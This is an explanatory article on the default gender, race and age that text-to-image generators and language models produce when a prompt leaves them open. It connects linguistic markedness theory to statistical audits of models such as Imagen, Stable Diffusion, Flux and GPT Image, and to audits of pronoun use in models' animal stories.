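# How generative models fill in unspecified gender, race and other group attributes

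## What an unmarked default is

Generative models produce text, images or other media from a written request, called a prompt. A prompt rarely specifies everything the result must contain. "A photo of an engineer" specifies an occupation and a medium but not the engineer's gender, age or skin colour, all of which a photograph of a face must show in some way. A model's default is whatever it supplies for a detail the prompt leaves open.

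Linguists have studied a related asymmetry since the 1930s. In many pairs of categories, people assume the "unmarked" member unless they hear otherwise, and have to name the "marked" one. For example, English speakers say "nurse" and "male nurse", but seldom "female nurse". A generative model's unmarked default is the distribution of attributes it produces when the prompt leaves them open. A prompt is explicit if it states the attribute under study and neutral if it doesn't, so "a photo of a woman engineer" is explicit about gender and neutral about race.

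### Defaults as distributions

One image reveals very little about a default. Most generators start each run from fresh random numbers, so the same prompt gives a different person each time, and a single male engineer is compatible with a model that draws men half the time or nearly always. The default is a probability distribution, written P(group | prompt): the probability of each group, given the prompt. For images it has this form:

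P(g | prompt) = Σ P(x | prompt) · [r(x) = g]

The sum runs over all possible images x. The bracket equals 1 if rater r places the person in image x in group g, and 0 if not. There are far too many possible images to compute the sum, so researchers generate n images from the same prompt, count the k images that r places in group g, and estimate the sum as k/n.

Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 8 of 10 images show a man, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 49% to 94%, or from an even split to almost all men. With 80 men in 100 images the interval narrows to 71–87%, and with 800 in 1,000 to 77–82%. Rare groups are even harder to measure. A group with a true probability of 2% will be missing from about 13% of 100-image batches, so its absence from one batch does not show that the model never draws it.

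The measured default can also change with the rater, even when the model stays the same. A generated engineer has an appearance but no identity, so a study measures perceived gender or perceived race, meaning the category that a person or a piece of software assigns on sight. Separate counts for each attribute can also mislead. A model might draw women half the time and people over fifty half the time, but never draw a woman over fifty.

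### How a model fills the gap

Developers train an image generator on a very large number of captioned images, mostly from the web. In the best-known design, the diffusion model, they add random noise to a training image and give the network the noisy image and a numerical version of its caption. The network learns to predict the noise. After enough examples, it can estimate what to remove to get closer to a plausible picture, for almost any degree of noise and any caption.

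A text encoder, a separate network, turns the caption's words into lists of numbers. Many image generators use the text half of CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. Words that appeared in similar contexts during training get similar numbers, so an association between "engineer" and men can enter at this step, before the system starts generating the image.

The system starts from pure noise. It uses the numbers that represent the prompt to predict the noise in the image, removes part of it, and repeats, often for a few dozen steps. No step sets gender separately. A jawline, a haircut and a shirt collar gradually sharpen together, and at some point a viewer would read the figure as a man or a woman. If most training images with captions like the prompt showed men, most starting patterns of noise will turn into images of men. A perfectly trained diffusion model would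 reproduce the mix of people in the training images that had such captions. Departures from that mix come from imperfect learning, the sampling settings, or a change to the prompt.

That last possibility is common in commercial products. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues, 2026) describes how systems from OpenAI and Google first pass the user's words through a language model that expands or edits them, a step that users typically cannot switch off. The P(group | prompt) that a user sees is then the default of the language model and image generator together. Some newer generators build an image piece by piece, as a language model builds a sentence, instead of removing noise, but the same definition of a default applies to them.

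A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Given "The engineer opened", it spreads its probability over "his", "her", "their", "the" and everything else. If the developer exposes these probabilities, a researcher can sometimes read the default directly, without sampling. A story about an engineer soon needs a name, and most names suggest a gender and often an ethnicity or a generation, so the default for a group is the total probability of all the names that readers would link with it. Text can leave these attributes unspecified for pages by using "the engineer" or "they". Pictures mostly can't, though a silhouette or a pair of gloved hands comes close.

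### Marked and unmarked terms

The idea of a mark began with sounds. Nikolai Trubetzkoy, a Russian linguist of the Prague school, studied pairs in which one member has a property, or mark, that the other lacks. For example, *d* has the mark of voice and *t* does not. Haspelmath (2006) points out in *Against markedness (and what to replace it with)* that phonetics alone did not settle which member was marked, since one could equally describe *t* as having the mark of tenseness. To decide, Trubetzkoy looked at neutralisation, where a language suspends the contrast. Only *t* occurs at the end of a German syllable, so *d* is the marked member in German.

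Roman Jakobson extended the idea to meaning in 1932. His example was a pair of Russian words for donkey. *Oslíca* means only a female donkey. *Osël* can mean a donkey of either sex, but in answer to "Is that a female donkey?" it means a male one. The unmarked word thus has a general use, in which sex does not matter, and a specific use, in which it means the opposite of the marked word. *Marked and unmarked* (Waugh 1982) discusses these as the zero-interpretation and the minus-interpretation. English has the same pattern in "lion" and "lioness". Bybee's *Markedness* gives the example of "poet", which can refer to a man or a woman, and "poetess", which can refer only to a woman.

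This double use is the part of the theory most relevant to image generation. A human reader can take "engineer" in its general sense and get through a whole article without picturing anyone, but an image generator has to turn the word into a specific person every time. If the pictures that accompanied the bare word mostly showed the unmarked group, the minus-interpretation is the likely outcome.

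Linguists have used several signs to tell which member of a pair is marked. One is extra form, such as the suffix in "lioness". Another is neutralisation. English speakers can ask how old a child is without implying that she is old, whereas "How young is she?" presupposes that she is young. The unmarked member is also usually more frequent. Joseph Greenberg counted words in Sanskrit, Latin, Russian and French texts and found singular nouns about three times as common as plurals. In English word counts that Haspelmath reproduces, "deep" occurs 97 times per million words and "shallow" 15, while "high" occurs 574 times and "low" 286. Most of this work concerns pairs, so it fits race and age poorly, because they have more than two values. Comrie, in *Markedness*, allows that the values of such a feature might be ranked from least to most marked, and the idea needs this form to apply to race and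 age.

### From grammar to social groups

By 1930, Jakobson thought that the asymmetry reached beyond grammar. In a letter to Trubetzkoy that year, which Wurzel uses as an epigraph in *On Markedness*, he gave the example of the Soviet secret police. They presumed that each person was a White Guard, an enemy of the revolution, until proven otherwise, so Soviet allegiance had become the marked element. Waugh later applied the distinction to male and female, white and black, hearing and deaf, and heterosexual and homosexual.

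The unmarked group need not be the same everywhere. In Maidu, a Native American language of California, the word *majdy* means "human being" and usually refers to a Maidu person. A white person is called *wolem majdy*, with a modifier. Greenberg took this as a case of markedness. Haspelmath gives a simpler explanation, that the word just means "human being" and listeners assume the most likely kind, because a speaker who meant an outsider would have said so.

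Sociologists adopted the terms "marked" and "unmarked" to describe what gets attention. In *Sociology of the unmarked*, Brekhus (1998) argued that the vast majority of social life is unmarked, but that sociologists give disproportionate attention to the marked. In a profile on Rutgers' *All Alumni* page, Brekhus describes marked identities as socially "specialized" and unmarked ones as "generic". The word "generic" fits a prompt like "a person" rather well.

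In *Masculine Defaults*, the psychologists Cheryan and Markus (2020) shifted the object of study from groups to traits. They define a masculine default as a culture valuing, rewarding or treating as standard the characteristics and behaviour it associates with the male gender role. They draw on Simone de Beauvoir, who wrote that "man represents both the positive and the neutral", which is almost exactly Jakobson's double use. They also distinguish privileging men from privileging masculinity. For example, the computer science department at Harvey Mudd College in California used to prize earlier programming experience, which male students more often had. This could put women off even if nobody treated them worse than men. After the department split its introductory course by experience and made other changes, women's share of its degrees rose from 10% in 2006 to 55% in 2016. The case illustrates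 the distinction, but it cannot isolate the effect of the default because several things changed at once. An audit that only counts men and women in generated pictures measures the privileging of men, so it would not detect masculine defaults in a model that drew equal numbers of male and female leaders but gave them all the same folded arms and dark suit.

Cheryan and Markus caution that research on American gender roles has mostly studied white, middle- and upper-class people, so "masculine" in this literature often means white and masculine. Lombard, Azpeitia and Cheryan (2021) argue that the culture of United States political leadership centres both whiteness and masculinity, and disadvantages women of colour most. This is a reason to measure gender and race jointly in image models.

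### Does the word "marked" explain anything?

Haspelmath thinks linguists should give up the term "marked". He counts twelve senses of it in the linguistic literature, including a more specific meaning, an extra suffix, difficulty of pronunciation, rarity in texts, rarity in the world, and restricted use. These senses overlap only loosely, and writers shift between them. He also thinks that one of them, rarity in texts, explains most of what the term is used to explain. People shorten what they say often and add words to what they say rarely, so frequency of use predicts which member of a pair will get the extra form. We call chicken eggs "eggs" but use the longer name for ostrich eggs. The same principle predicts reversals that are a problem for a fixed ranking, such as "priestess" having the suffix because most priests are men and "male nurse" having the modifier because most nurses are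 women.

His best example comes from the Mayan languages of Chiapas in Mexico, where *čih* meant "deer". When Europeans brought sheep, speakers called them "cotton deer". As sheep became more important, speakers dropped the modifier and *čih* came to mean "sheep". To mean "deer", they now put the word for "wild" in front of it. In one variety of Tzeltal, the bare word can no longer mean "deer". A change in what people talked about was enough to make "sheep" the unmarked meaning and "deer" the marked one.

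Haspelmath argues that neutralisation, the use of an unmarked word where the contrast does not matter, is unlikely to explain why unmarked words are so frequent. In Greenberg's counts, singulars make up 70–85% of nouns. For neutralisation to account for that surplus, 40–70% of all contexts would have to be neutral, which is implausible. Haspelmath also insists that the relevant frequency is how often people use a word in speech and writing, rather than how common the thing it names is. People mention dogs far more often than beetles, although the world has many more beetles.

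This objection is strong for generative models, because a training set is a record of what people wrote and photographed. If frequency alone explains defaults, and markedness adds nothing, a model's default should follow the make-up of its training data. The make-up of the engineering workforce should matter only so far as the data reflect it.

Defenders of markedness have replied to its critics, some more convincingly than others. Bybee agrees that the term has become so loose that it often means little more than "unusual", but maintains that the regularities Jakobson and Greenberg found are real and need explaining, and that frequency, the history of the forms and their meaning all contribute to them. Wurzel goes further. He distinguishes the facts, the theory that organises them, and the outside sciences that support the theory, and complains that both critics and users of the term confuse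 the three. His main example is front rounded vowels, such as the German *ü* and *ö*. Fewer languages have them, children master them later, people with aphasia (language loss after brain damage) often lose them first, and slips of the tongue more often replace them than introduce them. Wurzel concludes that these vowels behave this way because they are marked. His argument would be circular without independent phonetic evidence that rounding the lips with the tongue forward takes extra effort. Social categories have no such independent measure, so his defence does not apply to "woman engineer".

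A third reply is that markedness involves evaluation. In *The Sense of Grammar*, Shapiro holds that people cannot form oppositions without ranking the terms, and that markedness is this ranking, largely independent of the physical material. Word counts would then miss part of markedness. Haspelmath partly concedes this when he discusses Jakobson's example of the secret police, whose presumption of guilt was not based on the number of actual enemies. But he answers that such factors seem irrelevant to language and that "default expectation" describes them well enough. In a later paper, *Explaining grammatical coding asymmetries*, he restates the case in terms of predictability and efficient coding, again without markedness.

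The evidence favors Haspelmath's argument about grammar, but his alternative still allows for how often something appears in the world, in pictures and in captions to differ. These frequencies can differ because people find some things too obvious to mention. "Marked" and "unmarked" are still useful as plain labels for which group needs naming, but we should test each supposed consequence of being marked or unmarked separately.

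### Four predictions for models

The first prediction is that generic words yield the dominant group, which can mean either the more frequent group or the one with higher status. Men are both among engineers, but most nurses are women. If defaults follow frequency, "nurse" should yield women. If defaults treat men as the human norm, it should yield men, or at least a larger share of men than the data contain. Occupations where women are the majority are therefore the more informative test.

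People who write the image captions that models learn from can also be expected to name mainly the marked group. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions*, van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2017) found this pattern for ethnicity among Dutch, English and German describers, who rarely mentioned that someone was white. Van Miltenburg and colleagues explain in the same way why Japanese describers of mostly Western photographs often wrote "foreign".

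Another prediction is that models will draw named groups with more distinctive content. If captions mention a group mainly when it is relevant to the scene, the group's name will tend to appear beside costumes, festivals or other telling details, and a model will reproduce those details. Urman and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cheng and others in which GPT models used stereotyped vocabulary to describe marked groups and neutral terms for unmarked ones. The test for images is whether changing "an engineer" to "a woman engineer" alters the clothes, setting and pose more than changing it to "a man engineer" does. A difference alone is not evidence for the prediction, because an explicit prompt should change the result anyway.

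The last prediction is that explicit requests against the default fail more often, with the model returning the default instead. A request for a woman mover should return a man more often than a request for a man mover returns a woman. Where women are the default, requests for men should fail more often. This prediction has the least support from grammar, since nobody misunderstands "male nurse". It relies on the sense of markedness as difficulty, and the nearest parallel is the slips of the tongue Wurzel describes, in which speakers mostly replace the marked vowel with the unmarked one.

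One of these predictions can hold while another fails. A model might draw a man nine times out of ten for "engineer" and still draw a woman every time a user asks for one. Its default would be skewed but easy to override, and a single "bias" score would not show both.

### What to compare a default with

A share of men or women is high or low only relative to a reference distribution. Researchers use three: equal shares for every group, real-world shares, and the shares in the training data. In an invented example, women make up 16% of engineers in some country and 22% of the people in a model's training images of engineers. The model draws 10% of its engineers as women, and an altered version draws 30%. The 10% is below all three references, while the 30% is above the real-world and training shares but below an equal share.

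| Reference distribution | Women's share | Model at 10% | Altered model at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 40 points below | 20 points below |
| Real-world shares | 16% | 6 points below | 14 points above |
| Training-data shares | 22% | 12 points below | 8 points above |

The original model falls short on every comparison. It also shows bias amplification, meaning that the imbalance in its outputs (90 to 10) is larger than that in its training data (78 to 22). The altered version is harder to judge because it has closed half the gap to equal shares but overshot the workforce share by more than twice the original shortfall. Debiasing is any change to the data, model, sampling or prompt that aims to move a default towards a chosen reference, so whether it has worked depends on which reference is chosen.

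With more than two groups, one common summary is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(g) − Q(g)|

Here P is the model's distribution and Q is the reference distribution. With two groups, the measure equals the gap in the table written as a proportion, which is 0.40 for the original model against equal shares. It gives the size of a departure but not its direction, so a study also has to report which groups gained share and which lost it.

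Each reference requires a further choice. Equal shares depend on the list of categories, with 50% each for two genders and about 33% each for three. Real-world shares depend on the country, year and population chosen, and engineering students may differ considerably from working engineers. Training-data shares depend on whether one counts every picture of an engineer or only those whose captions contain the word "engineer". Outsiders can calculate these shares for open collections such as LAION, the web images and captions used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, but not for the private data of most commercial systems.

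## What models produce when no group is named

### How an audit works

To audit a model, researchers label the people in many images made from neutral prompts and compare the shares with a reference distribution.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) is a typical study. The researchers wrote 150 prompts, each describing a person by occupation, home town or surname, and asked for a plain ID photograph to make the faces easier to classify. Google's Imagen 4 Fast, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and Black Forest Labs' Flux Schnell each made 100 images per prompt. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then sorted the 45,000 images into five categories: White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. The researchers compared the results with US census data for the same occupation, place or surname.

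The average total variation distance from the US census was 0.31 for both Flux Schnell and Imagen, and 0.45 for Stable Diffusion. For Imagen, this means that about 31% of the images for a typical prompt would have to show someone of a different perceived race to match the census. Imagen drew too many white people, and it drew too few Black people for every prompt where their census share was above 5%. Stable Diffusion drew too few white people compared with the census, but Mucher and colleagues point out that its high share of Asian faces is closer to their share of the world population. Comparing the models with the world population might therefore have changed their ranking.

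They do not recommend the census as a target. Only about 5% of US lawyers are Black, and a model that matched this figure would reproduce the effects of past exclusion.

### Problems of measurement

Many audits generate only a few images per prompt. In the list of earlier work that Mucher and colleagues compiled, one audit used 1,016 prompts with six images each, and another used 105 prompts with 10 images each. Six images provide almost no information about how a model responds to a single prompt, though an average over a thousand prompts can still be precise. Such audits can support the claim that models draw more men than women overall much better than the claim that a particular model draws plumbers as men.

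Labels are a harder problem because a larger sample does not fix them. Researchers often measure agreement between raters with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of images on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Two members of Mucher's team labelled 300 of the images by race, with a kappa of 0.786. Their kappa with Gemini averaged 0.715. For the Hispanic category, a three-rater version of kappa was only 0.463, mostly because Gemini labelled people Hispanic whom the humans labelled white.

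Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, had similar trouble with FairFace, software that estimates gender, race and age from a face. It was right about gender 97% of the time, race 90% and age 73% on photographs of real people. In a separate test, 19 human raters correctly identified 89–97% of white, Black and Asian faces, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Wei and colleagues therefore merged those three groups into "Others". Their figures for white, Black and East or Southeast Asian faces are fairly reliable, but because of the merging, readers cannot tell whether a model leaves out Indians or Latinos in particular.

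Most audits of gender allow only two labels. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, tried adding "nonbinary" as an option. Their labelling model applied it to 332 of about 5.7 million detected people. They suspect that image generators rarely draw features people would read as nonbinary, and that labelling models rarely use the category. Nonbinary people also have no particular look, so counting appearances cannot show how often a model represents them.

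Lighting can change how skin tone appears in a photograph or generated image, even though skin tone seems more objective than race. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, an audit of Google's and OpenAI's image generators, Balestrio (2026) tried to correct for this by estimating the colour of the light from the brightest background pixels and adjusting the whole image. Balestrio then measured only skin, leaving out the eyes, eyebrows, nostrils and lips. The method could not remove the effect of makeup. The women often had blush, which made their skin register as redder and darker, so at least part of the measured difference in skin tone between women and men may come from makeup.

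Skin tone and race labels can also give quite different pictures of the same model. When the prompt was "a person", 71% of the Google model's images were type III or darker on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from very pale to very dark skin. Yet across all prompts, the race classifier labelled 96% of that model's images white. Skin tone can also differ within a single race label. On a lightness scale from 0 to 100, the people Mucher and colleagues counted as Black averaged 31.5 in Stable Diffusion's images and 50.1 in Imagen's.

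### Is the default person a man?

Balestrio's audit is unusually direct because its four prompts contained only "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone", followed by "photorealistic". Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5, in the versions available on 28 January 2026, made 400 images for each prompt. DeepFace software then estimated gender, race and age.

| Prompt | Women, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | Women, GPT Image 1.5 |
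|---|---|---|
| a human being | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| a person | 99.0% | 36.2% |
| an individual | 89.8% | 8.0% |
| someone | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| All four | 93.7% | 29.4% |

The two models gave similar results for race, with the software labelling 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white. It found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 images. If the labels are right, the probability that a Gemini image shows a Black person is very unlikely to be above about 0.2%, and the same is true for an Asian person. In GPT's 1,600 images, the software found 38 Black people and six Asian people.

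The models differed sharply on gender, which counts against the claim that generative models take "person" to mean "man". Gemini drew women 99% of the time for "a person", although Balestrio cites a 2023 finding by Ghosh and Caliskan that Stable Diffusion's images for the same words most resembled light-skinned Western men. Results also varied with the wording within a single model. GPT Image 1.5 drew almost no women for "a human being" but mostly women for "someone". Balestrio suggests that the model associates "someone" with women, but this restates the result without explaining it.

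A narrower version of the claim could still be true, in which the training data associates "person" with men for both models but later adjustments hide the association in one of them. Along these lines, Balestrio speculates that Google's developers tried to counteract a male bias and overshot, while GPT stayed closer to uncurated web data. The audit cannot test this because it covers only the output of the finished system, which may also rewrite the prompt before it reaches the model.

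Other audits also show that the male default is not universal. For *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) gave three generators the prompt "color portrait photograph of a person". Women made up 73.4% of the 192 images, although the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that men would appear more often. The share of women was 87.5% in Stable Diffusion XL, 84.4% in Midjourney 6.1 and 48.4% in DALL·E 3. The researchers coded gender by hand, and a second coder checked a fifth of the images and agreed every time.

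Adding "competent" to "person" lowered the women's share to 23.4% overall. In Stable Diffusion XL it fell from 87.5% to zero, with 64 men and no women, though the true share could be as high as about 5%. Adding "warm" instead left the overall share almost unchanged at 71.4%. These results fit the masculine defaults that Cheryan and Markus describe better than they fit a male meaning of "person", because the association with men in these images comes from a valued trait and appears even when "person" alone yields mostly women.

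Weinmann and colleagues made only 64 images for each combination of prompt and model, in March and April 2025, but the differences they found are far too large for sampling error to explain. Versions of a model can also differ as much as models from different companies do, so a claim about "Stable Diffusion's default" means very little without a version number and an exact prompt. Wei and colleagues got women in only 17.2% of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing".

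### Race, age and their combinations

White is a more common default than male, but it is not universal. Wei and colleagues generated 1,000 images with their neutral prompt on each of eight models. Overall, 49% of the faces appeared white, compared with about 11% of the world population by their estimate. In three models, the share was above 80%. Another model, Tencent's Hunyuan-DiT, produced about 90% Asian faces.

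Some of the excess of white faces in the Western models disappears when Wei and colleagues compare them with the United States and Europe instead of the world. But all eight models overrepresented young adults by both global and regional standards. People aged 20 to 39 made up 80% of the faces, and people over 60 only 0.5%. Balestrio's results are similar, with average estimated ages of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT. Youth is the most consistent default in these audits, yet it gets much less attention than gender or race.

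Counting each attribute separately can also hide missing combinations. In the Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium images, 17.2% of the people were women, 13.9% were Black and 97.4% were under 40. If these attributes were independent, about 23 of the 1,000 images would show a young Black woman, but only six did. Across the eight models, young Black women made up 1.3% of faces, against an expected 5.3% if age, gender and race were independent in the world population. Four models produced none, mostly because they showed few or no Black people of any gender, which a count by race would reveal. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the shortage appears only when the attributes are counted together.

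### Everyday scenes

Most requests describe a person doing something, and the scene influences who appears. Girrbach and colleagues studied this with 3,217 prompts covering 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The prompts opened with neutral terms, which were "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague". Two versions of Flux and three of Stable Diffusion each made 200 images per prompt.

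Software located every person in the images and cropped out the surroundings, so that a kitchen or a garage would have less influence on the gender label. Another model then labelled the crops. In a test, it matched human annotators' labels on 228 of 229 photographs. Girrbach and colleagues discarded images with no recognisable gender and images that showed both men and women, which left 2,293,295. Their results therefore do not cover how the models draw couples or mixed groups.

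They grouped similar prompts and averaged the women's share over the five models:

| Type of prompt | High shares of women | Low shares of women |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, mowing 3%, car maintenance 8% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60%, shops 55% | Baseball grounds 7%, car-related places 7%, industrial workplaces 9% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77%, furniture 64% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26%, musical instruments 27% |
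| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary work 90%, social work 90% | Installation 0%, construction 1%, woodworking 1% |

Many of these figures follow familiar stereotypes, but men are also more common overall. Only four groups of places had a majority of women. People associate some musical instruments with women, and women did appear more often with the flute and the violin than with the drums or the guitar, but men were still the majority for instruments as a group. Stereotypes seem to raise or lower women's share from a starting point below half.

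Girrbach and colleagues compared the models' output for 365 occupations with US workforce statistics. Female-majority occupations are especially useful in this comparison because they help show whether models exaggerate the existing majority, which would add women, or treat men as the norm, which would add men. In male-majority occupations, the models' share of men was higher than the real share 79–88% of the time, depending on the model. In female-majority occupations, the share of women was higher than the real share 61–63% of the time for the Flux models and 41–53% for the Stable Diffusion models.

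The models exaggerate male majorities very reliably and female majorities about half the time, so they seem to tilt towards men as well as exaggerating majorities. There are exceptions, such as dentists. About 40% of American dentists are women, but three of the five models drew women in at least 70% of their images of dentists. Girrbach and colleagues call the overall pattern bias amplification, but they compare the images with the workforce. A model could exceed workforce shares just by copying its training images faithfully, if those images were already more skewed than the workforce.

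The five models mostly produced higher shares of women for the same prompts, even where the exact shares differed. The choice between "a person" and "someone" had little effect overall, unlike in GPT Image 1.5, probably because an activity such as "mowing the lawn" gives a model much more information than the noun does. When the noun stands alone, small differences in its associations can determine the result.

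### Emergencies and emotions

In *EmergencyBias*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for images of emergencies in which people have different roles, with someone in danger and someone nearby. The scenes were a drowning, an apartment fire, a car accident, a flood, and falls on a subway platform and a city street. Three AI models labelled the images and settled disagreements by majority vote.

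When the prompt gave no demographic details, 86% of the people in danger and 69% of the nearest bystanders were men. Older people made up 8% of those in danger and 3% of the bystanders, and people with dark skin made up 5% and 6%. The high share of male victims fits better with a male default for a generic person in a dramatic scene than with the stereotype of a man rescuing a helpless woman. It could also reflect who has such accidents, or who appears in news photographs of them. Because the study uses equal shares as its reference, it cannot separate these explanations.

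Tang and colleagues did compare the emergencies with matching calm scenes. Their bias score for an attribute with n categories is the average distance from an equal share:

DBS = (1/n) Σ |pᵢ − 1/n|

Here pᵢ is the share of category i. With two genders, the score is the distance from 50%. It rose from 15.5 points in the calm scenes to 27.3 in the emergencies, equivalent to a change from a 65–35 split to 77–23. The scores for age and skin tone also rose, though the age score's target of equal thirds young, middle-aged and older people is rather arbitrary. Each model made only ten images per prompt, so the results for individual scenes are rough.

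Emotion words have a similar effect. Wei and colleagues added six emotion words, one at a time, to their portrait prompt and generated 1,000 images per emotion with each model. Men made up 58% of the faces when the prompt named no emotion, 74% for "sad" and 95% for "angry". The share of white faces rose from 49% to 81% for "disgusted" and 84% for "surprised". "Happy" left the gender balance unchanged and raised the share of Black faces from 8% to 19%. Sadness and fear both increased the share of men, even though people tend to associate those emotions with women.

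### Neutral wording in stories

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested how language models assign or avoid gender in stories about talking animals. They asked six models to continue a line such as "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". They varied the animal (bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit), the destination (river, farm, kitchen or store) and the randomness of the output, and collected 23,800 stories.

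Finkley and colleagues counted a character as masculine if the story used "he", feminine if it used "she", and neutral or ungendered if it used "it" or "they" or just repeated the animal's name. They used software to match pronouns to characters, since "she" might refer to a farmer instead of the bear. The software agreed well with hand labels on a sample of 200 stories. The human comparison comes from an earlier survey by Walsh and the data journalism site *The Pudding*, in which 1,327 people completed almost the same story. The last column of the table leaves out the neutral and ungendered stories.

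| Writer | Neutral or ungendered | Masculine | Feminine | Masculine share of gendered stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% | 78% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9% | 27.9% | 0.2% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 34.3% | 3.8% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 40.2% | 2.8% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6% | 62.7% | 1.7% | 97% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% | 97% |
| Average of models | 57.2% | 40.6% | 2.2% | 95% |
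| Human respondents | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% | 75% |

The models avoided specifying gender more often than people did, yet they produced far fewer feminine characters. GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its characters masculine, compared with 39.8% in the human stories and 40.2% for the older GPT-4o. The comparison with people is imperfect because the human respondents saw only the river version of the story, and the river was also the destination with the fewest masculine characters in the models' stories, at 31.6% on average.

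The river stories alone show why neutral wording did not lead to balance: the models replaced "she" with "it" at a much higher rate than they replaced "he". Masculine characters fell from 39.8% in the human stories to 31.6% in the models' stories, a drop of about a fifth. Feminine characters fell from 13.4% to 2.8%, a drop of almost four-fifths.

The choice of animal explains part of this. Birds and cats were the animals that people most often made feminine, according to Finkley and colleagues, and the ones that models most often left neutral. In the river stories, 89% of the models' cats were neutral or ungendered, compared with 53% of people's cats. For birds, the figures were 99% and 64%. Models avoided gender for dogs less often than people did, in 36% of stories compared with 43%. Across all four destinations, only 19 of 3,400 dogs were feminine.

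Neutral wording therefore replaced the feminine alternative, while the masculine default remained. This is close to Jakobson's account of unmarked words, except that the models split the unmarked word's two uses between two pronouns, using "it" when gender does not matter and "he" when the character has a gender. The models almost never used "she", and used "they" for a single animal in only two stories.

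It is less clear why the models do this. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh suggests that developers use neutrality to avoid gender bias in ambiguous cases. The large difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, both from OpenAI, is consistent with choices made late in training, but different training data could also explain it. The idea would be easier to test on OLMo 3, which is open source, than on the commercial models. OLMo 3 avoided gender most often of all, but its masculine share among the remaining stories was close to the human figure, so a high rate of neutral wording need not go with an extreme preference for "he".

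### Prompt language and the developer's country

If models learn their defaults from their data, a model trained on Chinese images and captions should have different defaults from one trained on American ones. Prompts in different languages might also bring out different associations within a single model.

Translating a prompt literally can add a gender that the English leaves open, because many languages have separate masculine and feminine nouns for occupations such as "engineer". Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, built a set of prompts that controls for these grammatical differences. They still found strong gender bias, which differed notably between languages. *BAFIS* (2026) compared English and German prompts about occupations and found that every model it tested favoured white faces in both languages.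 In Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the share of white faces rose by about 30% when the prompts were in German instead of English.

Wei and colleagues provide the most direct test of the developer's origin. Four of their eight models come from Western developers and four from Chinese ones. With the neutral English prompt, the models produced these shares:

| Model | Developer | Women | Black faces |
|---|---|---|---|
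| Flux Schnell | Western | 36.0% | 8.8% |
| Proteus 0.3 | Western | 3.0% | 0.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Western | 17.2% | 13.9% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 82.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 12.7% | 20.1% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 46.2% | 0.3% |
| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 47.2% | 20.0% |

Models within each group vary widely. Wei and colleagues conclude that the individual model matters much more than the region, citing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones. For gender, the divergence between the Western and Chinese averages was 0.006, while the average divergence was 0.30 between pairs of Western models and 0.13 between pairs of Chinese models.

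These numbers make the case look somewhat stronger than it is. Averaging four models before comparing them cancels out much of their variation. The Western average, for example, includes both Proteus, at 3% women, and SANA, at 95%. Comparing each Western model with each Chinese model would be fairer. Wei and colleagues also tested whether one group was further from the world population than the other and found no significant difference, but with eight models only a very large difference could have reached significance. The distance also doesn't show which groups are overrepresented, so a model with too many Asian faces can get the same score as one with too many white faces.

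Even so, the table shows little sign of a regional pattern in gender. The evidence for race is more mixed. About 90% of the faces Hunyuan drew were Asian, close to the Han Chinese share of China's population (about 91%), which shows that a Chinese developer can produce a model with a local default. The other three Chinese models drew far fewer Asian faces, and Kolors drew mostly white ones.

Translating the neutral prompt into Chinese made little difference. Wei and colleagues ran the translated prompt on the four Chinese models, and white faces remained overrepresented. For Hunyuan, Qwen and Wan2.1, they report a rise in the share of white faces in the main text but a slight rise in Asian faces in the supplement. These could both be true if the shares of other groups fell, but it would be unwise to rely on either.

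Kolors drew women in 46.2% of images for the English prompt but in only 0.3% for the Chinese one, although the Chinese wording was also gender-neutral. The other three models showed no similar gap, so this cannot be a general effect of Chinese. Wei and colleagues suspect that the cause is the part of Kolors that encodes Chinese text. In an English-only audit, Kolors would have appeared to be one of the most balanced models in the group.

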